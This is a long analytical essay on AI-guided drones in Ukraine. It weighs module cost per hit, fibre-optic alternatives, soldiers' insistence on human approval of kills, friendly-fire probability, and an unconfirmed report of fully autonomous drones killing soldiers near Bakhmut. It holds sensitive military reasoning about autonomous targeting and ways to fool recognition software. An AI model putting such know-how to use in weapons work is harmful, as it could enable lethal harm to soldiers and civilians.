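Published prices allow a more realistic calculation. Jajcay puts the materials for one FPV sortie at about $500. The Fourth Law's module costs roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent, and Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, estimated about $150 for a simple targeting system. Kirichenko quotes a price as low as $25. The next table uses the $70 and $150 prices. For Jajcay's team, it uses the 43 per cent figure, which excludes missions the crew declined, because those do not use up a drone.

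| Pilot's hit rate without a module | Break-even rate with a $70 module | Break-even rate with a $150 module |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (upper figure for most missions) | 17% | 20% |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | 49% | 56% |
| 50% (upper figure for highly skilled pilots) | 57% | 65% |
| 80% (Michael's skilled pilot) | 91% | 104% |

An average crew would recover the cost of either module if its hit rate rose slightly. A crew as good as the one Michael describes could never recover $150, because it would have to hit more than 100 per cent of the time. This explains much of the disagreement between manufacturers, who compare their products with typical pilots, and experienced commanders, who compare them with their best pilots. The CSIS estimate that guided drones need one or two attempts per target, instead of eight or nine, also assumes typical pilots, since eight or nine attempts mean a hit rate of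 about 12 per cent.

The calculation treats all hits as equal and ignores the danger of bringing more drones to the front. It also uses average hit rates, but against a jammer that stops nearly every piloted drone, as at Borysivka, even a skilled pilot's rate falls close to zero and the module is easily worth its price. An armoured target may still take more than one hit. In April 2025 a Russian vehicle covered in anti-drone protection survived a hit from one Bumblebee before a second Bumblebee immobilised it.

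Some crews have already paid for modules that did not work. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, and that interest had fallen sharply by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, which units then configured badly. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, so he has a reason to blame the kits rather than the technology. But the same article reports that few soldiers wanted to keep paying once they saw how poorly such upgrades performed.

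### Fibre-optic cable as the rival answer

Fibre-optic drones also defeat jamming, and they leave the pilot in control. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the technology company A19Lab and used to chair Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, said in September 2025 that cable had "turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting". He said the software often failed in unusual situations. Bohdan expected fibre-optic drones to become more common over the following year.

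Cable drones are now the majority in the National Guard, where Vivdych puts their share at 70 per cent. Several of these doubters serve in that force, which includes Typhoon and Khartia. Supply and price, as well as preference, affect which drones a unit flies, and the figure doesn't measure how often cable drones hit their targets. Still, it is better evidence of what units prefer than a few interviews.

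A cable drone avoids the faults that the sceptics describe because the pilot does the work that software would otherwise do. The battery also lasts longer without a radio transmitter to power, which makes new tactics possible. For example, a pilot can land the drone beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle.

Several operators told Jajcay, though, that they actively resisted using the cable. He had not flown cable drones himself. The cable can snag on obstacles and may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back, so these drones are said to be even harder to fly than radio ones. In mid-2025 cable was scarce, and a drone with 10 kilometres of it cost about twice as much as a radio drone with a similar range. At those prices, a $1,000 cable drone would have to hit about one and a half times as often as a $650 radio drone with a guidance module to match its cost per hit.

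Radio pilots also have ways to avoid jamming without AI. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone trainer about the contest over frequencies, in which operators look for brief weaknesses in the jamming. This takes skill, as does flying on a cable, so a good pilot whose targets are within the cable's reach has little reason to rely on software that may detect less than they can. Terminal guidance is more useful to a new pilot, or to a crew whose targets are beyond that reach.

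### How far software updates have helped

Supporters of the technology reply that frequent updates remove its faults, and the Bumblebee is a good example. Its developers analysed data from combat flights and released new software, which crews downloaded remotely. One of the drone's early attacks hit the entrance to a root cellar. In January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving truck, and the April attack on the armoured vehicle followed more updates. Serhii told The New York Times that at first only a professional pilot could fly the drone, but later "a newbie" could.

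Simpler tracking software follows a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a branch can break the lock. Azhnyuk says The Fourth Law's software recognises the target itself and keeps following it through shadows and tree lines. If so, it would address part of Volkov's complaint, though the claim comes from the manufacturer.

Reports from the second half of 2026 support the reply on jamming and moving vehicles. In July, Axe (2026) argued in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance had "largely solved" the jamming that had disillusioned Jajcay. He wrote that FPV drones received AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that longer-range drones with the same technology had been striking Russian supply convoys since spring 2026. Less than a year earlier, Lyuba Shipovich, head of Dignitas Ukraine, had said that AI targeting worked best against fixed objects such as radars,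 well behind the front, where it was also less likely to hit Ukrainian troops.

The state trial in September 2026 supports the same conclusion. Six of seven companies passed by hitting a moving target at least twice in three attempts. If every drone had a 50 per cent chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more companies would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. The drones as a group therefore probably hit more often than they missed, at least on a test range. Three attempts per company are too few to confirm a rate of 80 per cent.

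It is unclear whether target recognition has improved as much. The speaker quoted by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko praised AI for spotting targets a kilometre away that a person might not see, which contradicts the Unmanned Systems Forces officer. Updates since April might explain the difference, but so might a better camera or a target in the open. In October The Fourth Law showed NPR its drone following a single car along a dirt road, the kind of target Michael already thought suitable in March 2025. Neither report includes a test in a forest, at night or against decoys.

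The Ministry of Defence reported a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes, but launching ten times as many drones would produce the same increase without any improvement in accuracy.

Some faults need new hardware, such as a thermal camera or a larger battery, which a software update can't provide. Serhii expected night vision to arrive only with a new generation of Bumblebees. The software also has to keep up with Russian forces, who keep changing their decoys and camouflage, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers continually retrain their recognition models in response. In September 2026, the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* that the military had warned it needed even faster innovation, including in AI.

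## Why many soldiers want a human to make the final decision

Some soldiers welcome software that helps them aim, search or steer, but want a person to decide what the weapon attacks. This concern is separate from the complaints about missed targets and broken locks, which software updates may eventually resolve. Several soldiers fear that a machine would kill the wrong people. A few seem to think a machine should not make such a decision however well it performs.

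### Where soldiers draw the line

Mykola Zinkevych, call sign "Makar", commands NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade that fights with armed ground robots. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), he says he evacuated the wounded, then led an assault group until his battalion commander moved him to robots in 2024. He has good reason to like robots. He says destroying a dugout can take up to eight soldiers, and his unit sends two explosive robots instead. Another of its robots, armed with a machine gun, held a position for 45 days.

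Yet in April 2026 RBC-Ukraine quoted him as saying, "The final decision must always be made by a human." He asked how anyone could be sure that AI would tell friend from foe.

He had taken an even stricter position in December 2025, in the dev.ua interview *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky* ("SZChshnyky" is slang for soldiers who went absent without leave). He told the technology site that his unit were "partly autonomy haters". AI could help his operators aim and watch a sector, but he did not want it to make its own decisions, or even to drive an attack robot from one point to another. In his view, the robot replaces the soldier's hands on the weapon, so it does not need to be autonomous.

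Ukraine is pursuing a similar standard for ground robots. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* calls it "Level 4" automation, in which machines do most of the work but an operator always decides when the robot moves, fires or detonates.

A test pilot for the Bumblebee drone told The New York Times that "we need to leave the final judgment to the human being". The newspaper doesn't give his name or his reasons. Test pilots flew the drone in combat trials with several brigades, so he was probably closer to the fighting than the company pilots who demonstrate drones to reporters. His opinion matches the manufacturer's stated opposition to autonomous target selection.

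Danylo, call sign "Kasper", flies drones for the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade. According to Kirichenko, he insists that people stay involved, especially in life-or-death decisions, and accepts AI help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat. Vasyl, call sign "Whiskas", of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, argues that algorithms should not be trusted with human lives. Kirichenko paraphrases both men rather than quoting them.

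Taken literally, Danylo's condition would rule out some software already in use. The Bumblebee often marks foot soldiers, vehicles and bunkers before the pilot notices them. A pilot who approves one of those targets still makes the final decision, which is all the test pilot asked for, but the software identified the threat first.

Pavlo Horiachev, an engineer who teaches soldiers to use drones and ground robots, has a more practical doubt. "I do not believe fully automated missions against people will work very well," said Horiachev, who works for Dignitas Ukraine rather than a frontline unit. Developers train AI on large numbers of repeated actions, and an enemy who sees a weapon repeat itself often enough can work out how to defeat it. His example is the Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone that worked well for Ukraine early in the war but became less effective as Russia adapted.

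### A Ukrainian soldier labelled as Russian

The best-documented fear is friendly fire. *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports a case described by Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but people noticed the mistake and concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. Bondar said the software can still help with classification, but a human gives the final confirmation.

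She was reporting what others had told her, and did not name the unit or the system, or say whether the error happened in a test or in combat. But she had heard the same thing throughout the military, from units that attack deep inside Russia to those at the front, who told her they did not trust the technology yet. Engineers could already build a weapon that finds and attacks a target alone by combining one chip that recognises targets with another that flies the drone. The military did not allow it, she said, because the number of false positives was "still way too high". In her judgment, Ukraine kept human approval "more from a safety standpoint rather than an ethical one".

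She gives ethics more weight in her study for CSIS, where she writes that operators' power to override the machine keeps "critical ethical and strategic judgments" in human hands. Both statements can be true if the military kept people involved for safety and the ethical benefit followed. Sources similarly told Euromaidan Press in April 2026 that many Ukrainians were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire.

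Such a mistake could happen because both armies wear camouflage and use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Soldiers often mark themselves with coloured tape, but on the cheap 640-pixel camera in the earlier car example, an armband ten centimetres across would fill only about one and a half pixels at 20 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, so the software would detect the armband too late for it to be of much use.

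A pilot watching the same video could not see the armband either, but could learn from a map, a radio call or a surveillance drone that a Ukrainian patrol is in that tree line. The military hopes eventually to give every autonomous system a live picture of friendly and enemy movements, according to CSIS. A drone could then avoid attacking near Ukrainian positions while it was receiving updates. But if jamming cut it off for five minutes, a patrol could walk 400 metres from its last known position.

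The danger also depends on where the weapon is looking. Suppose it attacks every soldier it labels as Russian. If it gets a soldier's side wrong with probability e, and a share u of the soldiers it sees are Ukrainian, then the share of its attacks aimed at Ukrainians is

e × u / (e × u + (1 − e) × (1 − u)).

If software were wrong 5 per cent of the time and one in every hundred soldiers were Ukrainian, as might be the case well behind Russian lines, about one attack in 1,900 would be aimed at a Ukrainian. In a contested village where half the soldiers were Ukrainian, it would be one attack in 20.

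Zinkevych's robots work in places like that village. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025), he says he wants the robots to go in first and the infantry to follow. If a robot chose its own targets, Ukrainian soldiers would be approaching it soon after the attack, so his question about friend and foe is practical for his unit. The question matters less to a crew attacking a supply road far behind the front, where there are few Ukrainian soldiers to hit.

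### If the software made fewer mistakes than people

An objection based on friendly fire depends on how well the software performs. If a weapon identified soldiers more accurately than pilots did in the same conditions, insisting on a pilot's judgment would lead to more Ukrainian deaths than it prevented, and someone who cared only about safety should want the machine to decide. An objection that doesn't depend on accuracy would still apply. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helps lead the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that letting a weapon select its own targets is "a moral line that should not be crossed". Even a perfect record would not change his mind, because he objects to a machine making the decision at all.

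Meeting the condition would take extensive testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the software mislabels fewer than one Ukrainian soldier in 1,000, evaluators would have to test it on about 3,000 different examples of them without a single error. Ukraine has plenty of video to draw on. Kirichenko reports that one non-profit, OCHI, has collected 2 million hours from drone crews since 2022, although much of it presumably shows Russians.

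Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model could identify Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. He demonstrated this with pictures of combat vehicles, each with a percentage above it. Those figures appear to be the model's confidence in each label. They give little indication of how often the model is wrong, or whether it could tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

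Software errors can also do more damage than equally frequent human errors, because a fault in an update could affect every drone that carries it, while a tired pilot who misreads a picture makes one mistake. Horiachev's argument about repetition applies too. If Russian soldiers learned that a strip of coloured tape made the drones turn away, they would start wearing it, and past error rates would no longer predict future ones. A cautious commander might therefore want software that was much better than a person, and want engineers to keep testing it. Software could in principle meet these stricter conditions.

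Better identification would only partly resolve Horiachev's own doubt, since an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon even if it identifies everyone correctly. His doubt is still not a moral objection, because it would no longer apply if automated missions began to work well and kept working.

### Soldiers who surrender and civilians nearby

The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. None of the serving soldiers quoted above gave surrender as a reason for keeping a human in charge, but Zinkevych's unit is a good example of why it might matter.

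In summer 2025 his operators sent robots against a Russian position in Kharkiv region. He told Liuksikov that the task was to destroy the shelters so that infantry could advance. Instead, the operators took the Russians prisoner, and Ukrainian infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot or losing anyone. The operators were able to change the aim of the mission when the situation changed. A robot programmed only to destroy the shelters might have killed the men inside.

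In SOFREP's *Why the Laws of War Can't Keep Up With AI-Powered Killing Machines*, a former foreign volunteer who fought for Ukraine describes a video of Russian soldiers surrendering to a Ukrainian drone and following it with their hands up. He took this as a sign that some humanity had survived, but he had also seen videos of drones dropping grenades on wounded, unarmed men as they crawled. Drones of this kind normally have human pilots, who can accept a surrender or spare a wounded man but may choose not to.

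Developers could train software to recognise raised hands. If it did so more reliably than pilots, and always broke off the attack, a soldier worried only about unlawful killings might prefer it to a pilot who sometimes ignored the gesture. The software would also have to judge whether the surrender was genuine and what to do with the prisoners, which is harder than identifying a soldier. No operator could have accepted a surrender in the reported attack near Chasiv Yar, which Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also describes.

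The clearest statement about civilians comes from an official rather than a soldier. Small Wars Journal quotes the official as saying that Ukrainian forces operate where children and elderly people still live, and that letting ground robots decide whom to kill there "would be a very dangerous development, and Ukrainians are against that". The statement doesn't show how many soldiers agree.

This danger would remain even if the software labelled every object correctly. ZIR System, a company in the CSIS study, makes software that can detect targets including infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers at the front also travel by car, so a pilot may have a good reason to attack one, but a correctly identified car may be carrying a family. To judge who is inside, a pilot may need to know where the car came from, whether civilians still use that road and what the occupants did when they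 last got out.

International law also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. According to Dignitas Ukraine's account of Horiachev's views, current AI cannot reliably make such judgments in real combat. The word "current" suggests that better AI could overcome this objection, but it would need a much broader ability than telling a truck from a tank. The wording is the organisation's, and the doubts it quotes from Horiachev himself are about whether automated missions would work.

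### Who answers for a killing

Drone pilots often speak of responsibility without mentioning AI. Daryna, a 21-year-old who flies interceptor drones for Ukraine's Presidential Brigade, told Ward in *'In war you can't start over'* that the hardest part of her job was making decisions quickly, often on her own. She said the war had taught her that every decision has consequences, "and you alone are responsible for them".

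Her statement seems hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, though she was not arguing against such weapons. If a pilot attacks the wrong building, a commander or a court can ask what the pilot saw and why it looked like a target. If a machine selected the target, the pilot may never have seen the building. The commander approved only a search area, and the developer wrote software for thousands of attacks without knowing about this one.

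Better identification would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't clarify who should answer for those that still happened. A change in the law could help more, for example by holding the commander who launched the weapon responsible for everything it attacked. Human control doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake either. The New York Times points out that even guided missiles and bombs have often killed innocent people, frequently without accountability.

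The remaining moral objection is that a person should decide whether to kill, even if a machine would choose more accurately. Asaro objects that software decides who lives "without any sort of access to morality". The New York Times reports that Ukrainians who build or use these weapons often agree with him, but continue their work because of the war.

A critic could answer that a human decision makes little difference to the person who dies. Pilots may have only seconds to decide, and they may feel no sympathy. Yevhenia, a 22-year-old operator in the 10th Mountain Assault Brigade, told Ward that she had "no emotions" towards the Russians. On this view, a pilot's approval is valuable only if it prevents mistakes, which makes the moral objection another question about performance.

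A person can refuse to attack even a correctly identified target. The volunteer who wrote for SOFREP once asked his platoon commander whether he could use a grenade-dropping drone against a quiet Russian observation post. The commander said no, explaining that the Russians would retaliate if they started killing men at such posts, and that both sides preferred to get out alive. The post was a legitimate military target and nobody doubted it was Russian, so more accurate recognition would not have saved the men in it.

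The commander's refusal is only partly an argument for having a human approve each target. He acted as much out of self-preservation as mercy, and he could also have refused to launch an autonomous weapon. A person is harder to replace when the reason to hold back appears during the attack, as it did when Zinkevych's operators ended up taking prisoners.

### Which objections might fade

The quoted speakers do not divide neatly into a practical camp and a moral one. Some gave several reasons and others gave none.

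| Speaker | Main reason given | Likely effect of software that identified targets better than people |
|---|---|---|
| Military sources described by Bondar | Too many false positives | The objection would largely disappear |
| Zinkevych | Software may confuse friend and foe; robots do not need autonomy | The fear of friendly fire would fade, but he might still object |
| Horiachev | The enemy adapts to repeated behaviour | He might still doubt the weapon for practical reasons |
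| Danylo | People must stay involved in life-or-death decisions | He would probably still object |
| Vasyl | Algorithms should not be trusted with human lives | Unclear |
| Bumblebee test pilot | None quoted | Unknown |

Zinkevych's view is the hardest to classify. He says a human must "always" decide, which sounds unconditional, but he supports this with a question that a good enough test could answer. His comparison with a soldier's hands suggests another reason, which is that he sees the robot as a tool for a soldier who is still fighting, only from a safer place. More accurate software would not necessarily change that.

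Danylo comes closest to demanding a human decision unconditionally, because he emphasises what is at stake rather than how often the software fails. Even so, a person may demand a human decision in matters of life and death simply because errors there do so much harm. Vasyl's word "trusted" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that algorithms are not yet reliable or that no algorithm should have such power.

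If Bondar is right about the military as a whole, its support for human approval could weaken as the software improves. When she spoke to Nover, no Ukrainian law or regulation required that approval. The digital ministry had published a white paper, but it had no legal force and was meant to avoid limiting military AI. Bondar writes in her study that people could move towards higher-level supervision, still in control but perhaps less closely involved in each attack.

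## The view that survival outweighs the objections to autonomy

Better software might resolve the objections that depend on software mistakes, but some Ukrainians don't think their country can wait for it. Yurii, a former doctor who commands a platoon of FPV pilots, said that critics "should have stopped the war early on".

Here Yurii doesn't dispute what the critics say about the weapons. His point seems to be that people who failed to stop the invasion have little right to restrict how Ukrainians fight it. That is a strong reply to foreigners who don't share the danger they ask Ukrainian soldiers to accept, but a weaker one to Zinkevych, who commands ground robots in the same war and fears that AI would confuse friend and foe. Civilians near the front could not have stopped the war either, and they could die if a weapon mistook them for soldiers.

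### Serving soldiers who want more automation

Yevgeny Ievlev, a member of the Ukrainian Armed Forces with the call sign "Sheikh", commented for Komersant in June 2026 on the report that Ukrainian drones had chosen and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. He took the report as further proof that Ukraine was among the world leaders in unmanned technology, and said this technology had greatly reduced the effect of Russia's larger numbers. He also said that the quality of technology, rather than the size of the army, would decide future wars. His reasons for welcoming the news apply equally to drones that people fly.

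Other commanders asked in 2026 for particular tasks to be automated. Yuriy Fedorenko commands the 429th Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, known as Achilles. In a speech covered in dev.ua's *The commander of the ACHILLES unmanned systems regiment*, he proposed fitting supply robots with a machine gun that would detect enemy drones and open fire automatically. Russian drones target these robots, and a position cannot fight for long without supplies. He said a robot costs 1.5 million, presumably in hryvnias, and the gun would add 500,000, so saving one robot would cover the cost of three guns, not counting the robot's cargo.

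Brigadier General Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, wants to automate decision-making because he expects speed and accuracy to determine which side has the advantage. He hopes that interceptor drones will one day need only a target's exact coordinates, according to Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation*. But he described the purpose of automation as helping people decide quickly. Ukrinform's *Integration of modern military command and control systems and AI agents urgent* reports a similar argument for software that advises commanders. It also reports that Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, or about one every 80 seconds.

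Kyrylo Veres, commander of the K-2 brigade, praised Fedorov, the defence minister, as "on one wavelength with us". Kramer also reports in *Enter the killer robots* (2026) that some commanders think talk of a rapid move to unmanned battle is out of touch with the trenches. One such quarrel became public when an adviser to Fedorov criticised an armoured assault near Pokrovsk by a unit called Skala, which accused him of fantasies and suggested he enlist. That quarrel was about tactics, not whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

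Fedorenko wants automatic fire at other machines, and Lebedenko still has a person making the decision. Neither asked for a weapon that selects human targets without approval. Their statements show that serving commanders feel an urgent need for automation, but are poor evidence that those commanders would give up the human decision to get it.

### Officials and developers

Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026 and has never served in the military, goes further than any of them. In an interview that spring he told Kramer that "only autonomous weapons" could give the world security, and called them "the new nuclear weapons" that would protect the countries that had them. He expects machines to do all the fighting eventually, with no people in the zone around the front. When Kramer said human rights groups opposed such weapons, Fedorov answered that "the risks are not as high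 as you think". His aides said the technology for now mostly identified equipment, not soldiers.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's artificial intelligence centre, also argues from survival but asks for less autonomy. He told Gatopoulos and Arhirova, in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026), that AI was "about our survival". He said Ukraine had to decide faster than its enemy and AI could automate parts of the process from finding a target to destroying it, but this was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Britain's defence ministry helps to fund his centre, so he has a reason to reassure Western readers. His position is still coherent. If survival depends on speed, a country should automate whatever slows it down, and approving a target may not be the slowest step.

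NPR reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who supports Fedorov's programme, has warned the United Nations that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Nazar Bigun is the developer least comfortable with the technology. His Underdog module leaves the choice of target to the pilot, but he still said "we created the monster", a remark that Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) used in its headline. He continues the work and thinks Ukraine needs the technology, even though he accepts that its critics may be right about where it leads. That position is harder to hold than Fedorov's belief that the critics exaggerate the risks.

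Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, who sells AI-equipped drones, told NPR that AI gives the weaker side an "asymmetric advantage" and can make it "10,000 times more effective". No published hit rate shows an improvement close to that.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

The only detailed account of Ukraine letting drones make the final decision to attack people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, co-owner and chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center. He described the test to New Scientist, which published his account in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* adds that he was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

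According to Kokhanovskyy, the operation used ten quadcopters, which were programmed to fly three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched a set area and attacked whatever it found, with no link to an operator. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) quotes him as saying "We just launch it" and that whatever is in that area "will be dead". Pilots later flew other drones over the site and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit.

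Nobody else has publicly confirmed Kokhanovskyy's account. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called his statements the only evidence that such a weapon had killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal noted the same month that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the issue. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). For now, that system needs a human only at the last step.

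Even an honest witness could be wrong, because no one watched the ten drones strike and the crew had to infer the cause from what it saw afterwards. Artillery or a piloted drone could have hit the same truck. Video of the area from just before the launch or photographs of the wreckage would help to settle this, but none is public.

The retellings also differ, although they all go back to the same man.

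| Account | When | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dev.ua | Two years before June 2026 | Near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar | Several soldiers and a truck |
| Small Wars Journal, June | Two years earlier | Near Bakhmut | Two soldiers |
| Komersant | About two years earlier, "during the Ukrainian counteroffensive" | Near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar | No number |
| UNITED24 Media | Two years before August 2026 | Near Bakhmut | "A couple" of soldiers and a truck |
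| Small Wars Journal, August | Around mid-2024 | Near Chasiv Yar | Soldiers, no number |

The two towns are close together, so the places are compatible, but the dates conflict. Ukraine's counteroffensive took place in the summer and autumn of 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were the ones attacking around Chasiv Yar. A date in 2023 would make the test more remarkable, because Ukraine did not use AI-guided drones on a large scale until March 2024, according to Sakharchuk of Twist Robotics. Most accounts point to 2024, but they repeat a single statement, so they do not confirm each other.

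If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, which is a modest result. That would count as three hits, or only one if the soldiers were in the truck. Three hits in ten attempts are compatible with a true hit rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, a range that includes both ordinary and very good human pilots.

Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, told Komersant that the mode posed no risk to friendly forces because it switched on far beyond Ukrainian positions. He described it as software that takes over when the link fails, which is not quite what Kokhanovskyy described. Svitan's assurance depends on the drone's navigation being accurate. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the link, and an error of 10 per cent over five kilometres would move the search area by 500 metres.

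Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions have kept the project from going further. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry's rules ban fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Bondar had earlier found no law or regulation that required human approval. The restriction may be an internal rule that the ministry has not published.

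Only two soldiers are on record about the test. Ievlev welcomed it, while an unnamed Ukrainian commander neither confirmed nor condemned it. According to the news site InternetUA, the commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always made the key decisions, and that the military took great care to prevent civilian deaths.

### The argument from survival

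Konstantin Kryvolap, an aviation expert, told Komersant that letting AI decide on the use of force would make no practical sense in peacetime. In wartime, he said, the technology lets Ukraine strike even when jamming interferes with the operator's control. A peacetime army loses nothing immediately by leaving an autonomous drone unused, but a frontline crew whose link has failed may be unable to attack unless AI makes the decision, and the Russian soldiers they would have hit can go on killing Ukrainians.

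Supporters of autonomy do not regard waiting as the safe choice. By August 2026, years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had produced no binding rules, and Ukrainian soldiers had died throughout that time. The Cipher Brief describes the moral claim that if technology can take soldiers out of danger, a government has an obligation to use it. On this view, critics who object to a machine's mistakes should also count the people who die because it wasn't used.

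Ukraine is also in a different position from a great power that wants such weapons for a future conflict. It is defending itself, mostly on its own territory, and would suffer much of the harm from a faulty weapon, since the friendly soldiers and most of the civilians at risk are Ukrainian. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He was predicting what states do, which does not show that they are right to do it.

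The argument justifies machine target selection only if defeat would be worse than the harm the weapons would do, and if the weapons make defeat less likely. Supporters usually add that Russia will build these weapons whatever Ukraine does.

### Whether defeat would be worse

Ukrainians have some idea of what defeat would involve. After Russian troops left the town of Bucha in spring 2022, investigators found hundreds of dead civilians. Few critics of autonomous weapons would claim that a limited number of strikes on the wrong targets could be as bad as the occupation of the whole country.

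But the comparison is incomplete until it includes how much the weapons help. If D is the harm of defeat, p the amount by which the weapons reduce its probability and H the harm they do, the argument needs

p × D > H.

The argument is persuasive because even a small reduction in the probability of defeat could offset the harm from the weapons. If defeat would be 1,000 times as bad as that harm, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. But the argument fails if the weapons don't make defeat less likely, however bad defeat would be. They could even make it more likely. Friendly fire might make infantry unwilling to advance near the drones, or an attack on civilians might lead other countries to withdraw some of the support Ukraine depends on.

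Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots would reject weighing survival against the objections at all, because the moral limit he draws applies however high the stakes are. Armies already accept some limits like this. For example, a commander who is losing may not kill prisoners, even if it would help. Someone who defends autonomy on grounds of survival has to explain why Asaro's limit is different. One possible answer is that killing prisoners wrongs them whoever decides to do it, whereas an enemy soldier in a trench is a lawful target for a pilot, so a machine that attacks him does him no further wrong. Asaro would disagree, since he thinks it matters morally who or what makes the decision.

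International law offers little support for this argument. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. But the court did not question the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which applies even to a country that is losing.

### Whether Russia will do it anyway

There is good evidence that Russia is trying to build autonomous drones. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a race between Russia and Ukraine to escape jamming and rely less on human operators. It also reported a Russian drone said to choose its own targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that both armies had used AI in combat to recognise targets, navigate and guide drones to them. She thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands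 of fully autonomous drones would be on the battlefield within a few years. Ukraine also cannot expect a treaty to hold Russia back, because Russia, like the United States and China, tends to resist binding rules.

How Ukraine should respond is less clear. A Russian drone that needs no radio link is immune to jamming, so Ukraine will need other ways to stop it, such as the interceptors and automatic guns that Lebedenko and Fedorenko want. Those weapons attack machines, so Ukraine could build them in large numbers and still require a pilot to approve every attack on people.

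Matching Russia might make sense if its autonomous drones gave it an advantage that only similar drones could offset. In an August article in Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako of Cambridge University warns that the same reasoning applies to both sides. Once one army shows that such weapons are effective, its rivals feel they have to follow, and going back becomes very difficult. Each government can then truthfully say that the other would have done it anyway. That is a good reason for states to agree on limits, but it helps Ukraine little if Russia won't agree to any.

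### Whether autonomy would change the outcome

The evidence for this view is the weakest. Euromaidan Press wrote in April 2026 that full autonomy, if possible, "may" help turn the tide for a country that is running out of soldiers. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, had predicted that by 2027 humans would be "fully or partially removed" from decisions about attacking targets. That forecast could hardly prove false, since software that proposes targets could already count as partial removal. It is also a forecast of what armies will do and doesn't address who will win.

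Fedorov's theory of victory is to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, which he says would first slow the invasion and then halt it. Machine target selection would have to inflict casualties that piloted drones cannot, and Fedorov has not published an estimate of how many.

Successes with other kinds of AI do not show how well machines select targets. CSIS found that Ukrainian systems used AI for separate functions, such as tracking a target or analysing video, and typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. Mex, for instance, chose his long-range targets himself. Kokhanovskyy's is the only reported trial of machine target selection against soldiers, and it produced one to three hits.

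Better software could change this quickly, and a supporter might reply that nobody can prove a weapon decisive before using it on a large scale. That is a fair argument for more testing. Ukraine could test the weapons on empty vehicles, or in combat with a pilot who watches the video and can stop the attack, and learn most of what it needs to know before any machine chooses a person to kill.

### Whether an exception would end with the war

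McAuliffe worries that the incentive to use more autonomous drones will "completely push aside" human judgments about proportionate force and the safety of civilians. An emergency gives commanders a reason to relax a rule, but nobody has to restore it afterwards, and by then the army will have bought weapons and trained crews to work without it. Mako adds that drones with no link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators would struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful. A government would then lack evidence that might persuade it to restore the rule.

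Ukraine could reduce this danger by setting limits in advance. For example, it could let machines select only vehicles as targets, and only in areas with no civilians, and require each drone to store its video for review if anyone recovered it. A supporter who appeals only to survival should readily accept that the permission would end when the fighting stopped. Fedorov might object, because he compares autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons, which countries keep in peacetime to deter attacks. By that reasoning, Ukraine would still need its autonomous drones after the war.

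## Whether choosing a target before the link fails counts as human control

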